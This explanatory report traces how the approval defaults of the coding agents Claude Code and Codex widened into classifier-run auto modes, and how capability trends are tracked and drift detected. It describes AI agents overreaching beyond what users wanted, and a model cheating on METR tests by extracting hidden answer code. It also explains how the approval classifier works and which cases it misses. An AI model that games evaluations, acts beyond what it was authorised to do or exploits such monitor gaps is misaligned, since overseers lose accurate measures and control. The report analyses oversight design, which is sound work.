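Readers of the O-ring history today know which anomaly mattered, but engineers at the time were dealing with many others, on a vehicle they expected to return with some damage. The January 1985 launch followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so few of them expected such cold again. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan was wary of hindsight, so she worked from documents written at the time before she interviewed anyone.

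Her theory has a selection problem that careful use of documents cannot fix. Researchers usually look for normalised deviance after a disaster, which is like studying temperature using only the flights with damage. Few people write books about organisations that accepted a string of anomalies and never had an accident. Investigators reached similar findings about NASA after foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing and the shuttle was lost in 2003. This makes the pattern more credible, but they too were investigating a disaster. It remains unclear how often accepting small departures ends badly.

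Some rules are also worth relaxing. People write many of them before they have any experience, and a rule that no gas may ever touch an O-ring might have turned out to be stricter than necessary. An office that made staff approve every document its agent opened would probably be right to stop. To the people involved, this kind of learning can feel the same as drift. One way to distinguish them is to decide in advance what result would count against the change. Exceeding Thiokol's calculated maximum of 0.090 inches could have been that result if NASA had agreed in 1984 to stop flying when a ring lost more than that. Instead, Thiokol and NASA explained the excess after it happened.

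A long clean record is evidence of reliability when failures would be visible. If an agent has paid 10,000 ordinary invoices and someone has checked every payment against the bank statement, the rule of three puts its error rate on such invoices below about 0.03%. Requiring a signature for each one because the agent might still fail would waste time. When people notice only some failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), where *n* is the number of runs and *d* is the chance of noticing a failure. If *d* is one in ten, a hundred apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 30%. Suppliers tend to complain about a wrong payment, but nobody may complain when an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address.

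## How the permissions of coding agents widened, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It can ask for approval hundreds of times in one session, so its users face the same choice as the accounts office, but far more often. In October 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its users to approve nearly every change. By December 2026, it asked about very few by default. Anthropic published its reasons and a good deal of data as it made these changes, so this is one of the best-documented cases of expanding permissions.

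### From manual approval to auto mode

| Date | Step | Who approves an ordinary command by default |
|---|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | Starting point | The user |
| 20 October 2025 | Anthropic adds an optional sandbox | The user |
| 24 March 2026 | Auto mode appears as a preview for Team customers | The user |
| 10 July 2026 | Auto mode opens to all users | The user |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans | A second AI model on those plans, the user elsewhere |
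| Late October 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default in most Claude apps on those plans | The same, but in more products |
| By 2 December 2026 | Auto mode is the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan | A second AI model |

At first, Claude Code could read a project freely but had to ask before changing a file or running most commands. Users could avoid the prompts by writing rules into a settings file or by clicking "don't ask again". They could also turn off all prompts by starting the program with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which Anthropic advised using only on isolated systems.

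Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that uses the operating system to confine a coding agent's commands to chosen folders and approved internet servers. The agent runs commands inside those limits without asking and needs the user's approval to go outside them. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This was only partly an expansion, because the agent asked less often but its commands could reach less.

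In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides in place of the user whether each proposed action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described it as a middle path between approving every action manually and skipping all checks, and recommended using it in isolated environments. By September, about six months after the launch, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed no isolation requirement for hands-off work in auto mode and described a sandbox as an extra layer of defence.

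The change of default took effect on 14 August, as Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA*. Users who had never chosen a mode moved to auto mode and saw a notice. Those who had chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code could ask them once whether they wanted to switch. In September, some prompts about a single command also offered the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which let a user approve that command and hand most later decisions to auto mode with one keystroke.

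In September, Anthropic listed deleting critical folders among the actions that Claude Code would not approve automatically in any mode. By December, users who bypassed permissions could also turn off the prompt for these deletions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. But the same revision added a setting that makes Claude Code ask before it writes outside the folders it is working in.

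People who build the product seem to have adjusted quickly. In a conversation published by Willison, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team joked that auto mode, then only a few months old, had "always been here", and added, "It's kind of crazy how much amnesia we have". One remark is weak evidence, but it fits the suggestion that expectations about agents can change much faster than expectations about weather.

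### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and actions that match narrow rules the user has written.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because programmers can usually inspect and undo them with version control, software that records each change.
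3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage examines only the blocked actions, reasoning step by step, and cut that figure to 0.4%. But it also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

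At both stages the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those files and pages and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without this context, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

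The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action would help with the task. A request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) does not authorise the agent to delete branches from a shared server. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running where no person can answer.

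Auto mode is stricter than manual mode for some users. Many had written rules that let Claude Code run any Python program. Such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so these rules permit almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules until the user leaves it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Employees had refused the action at the time, or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of these cases, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted something else as consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Such an approval served as a precedent, much as the first accepted anomaly did at NASA.

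### OpenAI's Codex

The permissions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, widened in a similar way but from a different starting point. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex could already edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but only inside a sandbox with no internet access. It asked the user before doing anything else. As with Claude Code, one flag removed both the approval prompts and the sandbox.

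In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether to approve Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* reports that sessions then stopped to wait for a person about 200 times less often (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). It illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

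The reasons resemble Anthropic's. Users tired of approval prompts were switching to full access, approving commands they did not understand, or writing rules that were far too broad. For example, one settings file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with every check turned off.

Auto-review widened Codex's permissions, since a person would previously have had to approve those 713 actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same, which is accurate about what Codex can reach without review.

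OpenAI did not go as far as Anthropic, at least at first. In May 2026 approval requests still went to the user by default, and Auto-review was optional. *Codex CLI* releases in August widened permissions in some ways and narrowed them in others. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a new flag that makes Auto-review easier to turn on and a check that stops Codex from using credentials in projects the user has not marked as trusted. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that the Linux sandbox later began to refuse requests it could not evaluate.

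### What users did before auto mode

Before March 2026, approvals in Claude Code fell mainly because users chose to give fewer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, during that period, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

The most experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts work to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. The Decoder was more sceptical, pointing out that users were not intervening much more often.

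Interruptions are also an uncertain sign of safety. Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing technical information (32% of cases), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm. Users also interrupt only after they notice something, and by then an agent on full auto-approve may already have deleted a file.

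Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval as growing trust, but the study compares users at different levels of experience, and people who run 750 sessions within a few months may have been less cautious from the start. Fatigue and time pressure also seem to play a part. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

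The longest turns also grew longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, perhaps partly because the many new users gave Claude less freedom. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. The three-month increase therefore describes only very unusual sessions.

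Meanwhile, agents with permission to run commands were doing more serious work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent operating software, such as releasing it to users or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. People still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each of their messages led to around ten actions by the agent. A user can therefore stay in charge of a project while knowing little about the individual commands.

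### Deployment overhang

Deployment overhang is the gap between the autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy people give it in practice. Anthropic's February study found signs that this gap is large. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

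METR's five hours is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude worked, and a fast model might finish five hours of human work in much less time. The growth in the longest turns is better evidence. It was smooth across the release dates of new models, but if better models had been the only cause, the length should have jumped at each release. Anthropic's employees also intervened less over the same months, falling from 5.4 times per session in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, the models were also improving during those months.

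The size of the overhang depends on what counts as handling autonomy. A model that succeeds half the time is useful if someone tests its work afterwards, but that success rate doesn't justify letting it change a payment system unsupervised. So some of the overhang is caution, which may be justified.

An overhang matters for gradual expansion because permissions can catch up with capabilities without any new model. Users widen permissions one setting at a time, but a company can widen them for most of its customers in a day by changing a default.

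### Approval fatigue and the August data

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to exploit this fatigue by wearing reviewers down until they approve something harmful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that fatigue had made manual approval ineffective. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

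These rules are standing permissions, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices "silently widen the trusted surface". The growth in rules is stronger evidence of drift than the approval rate, because a high approval rate need not come from fatigue. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them, and OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99%.

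To test whether people could spot a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing harmful ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

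| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

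Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The decline may reflect fatigue, or the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts by the time theirs appeared may have been hastier than the rest. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The prompts themselves may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that prompts people could not interpret contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

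### Oversight given up, or a failing check replaced

Together, these steps can look like people gradually giving up oversight. Anthropic asked users to approve commands, and many stopped reading the prompts or turned them off. The company then cited this behaviour as a reason to remove most prompts by default. Each step was easy to justify given the one before, but a customer in October 2025 might well have objected to the arrangement of December 2026. Auto-approval also contributed to 80 of the 290 file incidents, although a collection of incidents can't be used to estimate how often auto-approval goes well.

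The change can also be read as replacing a failing check with a better one. Someone who approves commands without reading them provides very little oversight, so the rule in force in October 2025 produced less oversight than it appeared to. Anthropic also tested the replacement first and had outsiders attack it, rather than relying only on a period without disasters, which is the mistake at the centre of normalisation of deviance. Apollo Research supplied attacks that led the company to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's tests then fell from 12% to 7%.

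Both readings can be right, because one is about who decides and the other is about how many dangerous commands get through. Which matters more depends on the user. Auto mode benefits someone who had been bypassing every check, and probably someone who approved everything. But Anthropic's engineers wrote that it is "arguably a regression" for a person who reviews each action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

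The switch in August did not match these differences well. It put careful reviewers who had never changed the settings into auto mode, while users who had chosen to bypass all checks could continue to do so.

The evidence for the better-check reading also has limits. Nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which chose the comparisons and has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without stopping. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them and they had little reason to know which files mattered. People may be more careful with their own work, though the 97% approval rate and the spread of broad rules give reason to doubt that most are. Most importantly, the study compared the classifier with people who were mostly not paying attention, so it does not show how the classifier compares with a programmer who sees five clearly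 explained requests a day.

Data from real use supports Anthropic but is incomplete. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also leave out how often each kind of session was flagged. For example, if the system had flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.72 per 1,000 sessions compared with 0.63.

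In the experiment, testers let through 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%. If auto mode led people to give agents so much more work that the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as before. A single classifier also has the same weaknesses for every customer, whereas careless people make different mistakes. One such weakness is ambiguity. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions in a benchmark of deliberately unclear requests.

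There are also alternatives to constant prompts or a classifier. The sandbox removed most prompts at Anthropic and left a person to decide about the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help people focus on the few that can't. In May 2026 Anthropic described limits on what an agent can reach as the other main way to contain harm, since any classifier will sometimes miss something. With such limits, a user can approve far fewer individual actions without depending entirely on the classifier.

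## Seeing capability growth before it is deployed

When Anthropic and OpenAI changed what their coding agents may do unasked, they could list the changes. No developer can list a new model's abilities as exactly, so people have to test for them. If testers plot the results of many models against their release dates, they can also estimate what agents will be able to do in six months or a year, which gives people time to decide what to permit before the capability arrives.

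### From timed tasks to a trend line

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and usually reports it at a 50% success rate.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one expert takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), and the ordinary average is five. An AI agent then attempts every task six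 times, and METR checks the results for cheating.

Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to the results. It can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so METR reads the horizon off the point where the curve crosses 50%.

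The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points imply that *b* is about 0.58, and the same curve puts the 90% horizon at about seven minutes.

Retrying a failed task doesn't always help. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knew the work well would often be faster.

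METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. Each doubling takes up the same height on this scale, so growth at a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. Two models are enough to estimate a rough rate. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out just over seven months later with a horizon 2.6 times as long. That is 1.4 doublings, or about one every five months. A line fitted to many models is less affected by an error in any one of them. In a 2025 paper, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

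### A year's growth from five hours

A horizon that starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months reaches *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. If it started at five hours in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours after twelve months (three doublings). If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 16 hours in the same period (1.7 doublings).

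| Date | Forecast, seven-month doubling | Forecast, four-month doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 7 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | 10 hours | 17 hours | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| November 2026 | 16 hours | 40 hours | Beyond what its tasks can reliably measure |

Opus 4.6 was ahead of both forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol has three results because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust. The interval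 around the 11.3-hour estimate contains both June forecasts, so that estimate can't show which doubling time was right.

The twelve-month forecasts are even harder to check. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has few tasks that long, and in its January update METR (2026) said it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. So these tasks no longer measure the strongest models well.

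The starting point was uncertain too. After the January update, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. That gap is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of growth at the faster rate. A forecast based on this model alone could therefore easily be wrong by several months, even if the doubling time were known exactly.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This was a reasonable substitute for the missing measurement, but extrapolating from a trend cannot show that a model has departed from it.

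### Hacking tasks and a general index

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies the same idea to hacking. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. Experts were timed attempting over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are expert estimates. To compare models over time, the institute uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

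In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over a year, horizons grow 2.8-fold at the old rate and 5.9-fold at the new one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

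These tasks can't measure exactly how far ahead the two models were. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit therefore keeps the trend measurable, but results under it understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

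Later, the institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview and tested it on simulated company networks. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at an attack that no model had completed before. The model's capability had increased while its name stayed the same, so a record that listed only named releases would not have shown the increase.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks general ability instead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a new record on release. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models without this feature, the record had risen by 6 points a year.

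Epoch also publishes a 90% range for the next record, which accounts for errors in the scores and how far models usually fall from the trend line. For early December 2026, the trend line reaches 169 points, with a range of 165 to 175. A new record well outside the range would suggest that the trend had changed, although statistical tests for drift need more than one result to distinguish a change from noise.

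### How far Mythos was ahead of trend

Nearly every new flagship model beats its predecessor on something, so comparing the two doesn't show whether an improvement is unusual. A trend line shows how much improvement people should have expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index, fitted a line to the scores since early 2025, and looked for the date at which the line would reach Mythos Preview's score.

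Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations in April 2026. Its score was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so at the past rate of progress, a model that good would have been expected around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

Some people had looked at individual tests and seen no jump. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Mythos Preview scored almost exactly on trend in CTI-REALM, a Microsoft test, and only slightly ahead of a publicly available model in CyberGym. Epoch's notes suggest that the CTI-REALM result may reflect two things: the score Epoch used came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and the test measures defence, while most of the others measure attack. Epoch suspects that CyberGym is close to saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the achievable maximum that a better model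 cannot score much higher. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became clear only with newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Most of the tests in Epoch's index measure whether a model can exploit a flaw that has been described to it. There is less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the code of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. There was no unsaturated test of finding flaws, so Epoch had no trend line to show whether this ability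 had jumped.

A single result ahead of trend also doesn't show whether progress has sped up or one model was unusually good. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, thinks society's response should depend on the model's absolute ability and the overall trend, not on how far it leads its rivals. He adds that steady improvement can still produce a huge jump in practical effects. A model that can almost complete an attack is of little use to an attacker, but a small, predictable improvement may be enough for it to succeed.

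### Saturated tests, chosen tasks and broken trends

Harder tests soon become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". ExploitBench had helped to expose the Mythos jump, but OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't register any further progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, but Epoch estimates that only about 65% of the flaws in that test permit the required attack, so the model may already have been two-thirds of the way to the maximum score.

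The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of improvement as well as the measured level of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four data sets and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. Three of the four measures had sped up, and two separate straight lines described these best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The three that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

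METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth, but from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when software checks only whether it passes certain tests. A firm that wants to know how well an agent processes invoices should therefore test it on that task.

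Trends can also break. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, forecast the length of task that models could do without first writing out their reasoning: seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes for that model, so it reached in 2026 roughly the level forecast for 2030. Breaks can be hard to date even in hindsight. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration of its index to April 2024, five months before the reasoning models that its later analysis uses as the dividing line.

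### Models the public has not seen

Most public trend lines include only released models, but a company's staff may use a stronger model for months before its release. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of Epoch's index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

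Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Epoch's public data even look like a pause. Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June, and no model released by mid-August beat it, which left the record about two points below the trend. That gap is only seven weeks' growth and well within the margin of error, but anyone watching public releases that summer had little reason to suspect an acceleration inside Anthropic.

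METR's estimate has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because it might help competitors. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real gains, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls that number very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the permissions a company gives its models internally can speed up capability growth, and a forecast based on past releases would not account for this.

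Outside testing before release shortens the delay. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the date Epoch gives for the model's release, which left little time to prepare. OpenAI also had the right to review the report first. A company's own reports may not make up for these limits. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

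### From test scores to permissions

A capability trend is most useful for predicting when people will want to grant a permission. Suppose closing the month's accounts would take a competent newcomer eight hours, and the office manager would consider handing it over once an agent succeeded 80% of the time. Reaching that point from a horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025 requires 4.2 doublings. If agents started at the same level in accounting as on METR's software tasks and improved at the same rate, they would be ready after about 17 months with a four-month doubling time, or 29 months with a seven-month one. The manager can't plan for a particular month, but can expect the request in 2027 or 2028 and decide now which payments will always need a signature.

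People can also use capability trends to anticipate that better models will be able to do more with the permissions they inherit, such as the right to message buyers. Because a sandbox is software, progress in exploiting software flaws also means that a sandbox that contained a weaker agent may not contain its successor, even if nobody changes a setting.

A model's measured capability is a poor guide to what it will be permitted to do. In October 2025 Claude Code asked before nearly every change, while Codex could work unasked inside its sandbox, and no test score would have predicted that difference. Anthropic switched most users to auto mode in August 2026 after finding that they approved almost every prompt, so the change had more to do with users' behaviour than with the model's time horizon. A jump in capability can also lead to tighter access, as when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview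 to selected organisations. Companies' safety policies can tighten controls deliberately by setting capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards are required.

Time horizons also don't measure how much damage an agent does when it fails, which a manager would need to know before granting a permission. Two agents with the same horizon fail equally often, but one may stop and report that it is stuck while the other deletes a folder or pays the wrong supplier. These outcomes are both recorded as failed tasks in METR's curve.

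## Telling a slow trend from noise

Time horizons have been doubling within months, so their growth is visible even when each estimate is rough. A trend is harder to detect for a company watching how its own staff use an agent, because the change in any one week may be much smaller than the usual difference between weeks. Judging by eye is unreliable, since many people in the lake-freeze experiment saw a sudden shift in a steady trend. Statisticians have worked on the same problem in factories for about a century, and their methods apply fairly well here.

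### Three tests for drift

Suppose the company records each week the share of agent sessions that run unsupervised, with nobody approving the agent's actions. The share has averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so it is between 18% and 22% in about two weeks out of three. It then begins to rise by half a point a week.

The company could compare each week with the week before, or with the fixed baseline of 20%. It could also use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954. This method adds up how far each week lies above the baseline:

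S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Here x(t) is the share in week t, and S(t) is a running total that starts at zero. The company subtracts an allowance, k, every week so that trivial excesses do not add up. The total never drops below zero, so a run of weeks with a low share cannot offset a later rise. When the total passes a chosen alarm level, someone investigates.

Suppose k is 1 point and the alarm level is 10 points, ignoring random variation for now. In week 3 the share is 21.5%, or 1.5 points above the baseline. Subtracting k leaves a total of 0.5 points. Week 4 adds 1 point, week 5 adds 1.5, and so on.

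| Week | Share | Rise since last week | Above the last four weeks' average | Above the 20% baseline | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 23% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 24% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 10.5 (alarm) |
| 13 | 26.5% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 6.5 (alarm) | 33 |

CUSUM triggers an alarm in week 8, and a limit of 6 points above the baseline triggers one in week 13. A 6-point limit on the weekly change never does, because the share rises by only half a point each week. Comparing each week with the average of the previous four doesn't help either, because that average rises with the share and the gap settles at 1.25 points. After a year the share would be 46%, and neither of the last two methods would have triggered an alarm.

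CUSUM also roughly dates the start of the change to the last week when the total was zero. Here that is week 2, so investigators should look at what happened around then rather than in week 8.

### The price in false alarms

Real data vary, so any alarm will sometimes go off when nothing has changed. Statisticians measure this by the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from the statistical software maker SigmaXL, gives 370 readings for a limit of three standard deviations in either direction. SigmaXL calculates 465 for CUSUM with the settings used here. The company is watching only for rises, which roughly halves the number of false alarms, so it can expect one about every 740 weeks from the 6-point limit and every 930 weeks from CUSUM.

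The limit on weekly change is worse in both respects. Each comparison involves two noisy numbers, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points and exceeds 6 points about once in 59 weeks even with no trend. With the half-point trend, it exceeds 6 points about once in 39 weeks, and nobody could tell which alarms the trend helped cause.

Random variation also shortens CUSUM's lead over the fixed limit. A single unusually high week can exceed the limit, so the fixed limit has an even chance of raising an alarm by week 9. CUSUM has a bigger advantage when the share rises slightly and then levels off. If the share rises to 22% and stays there, CUSUM takes about 10 weeks on average to raise an alarm, while the 6-point limit takes about 44.

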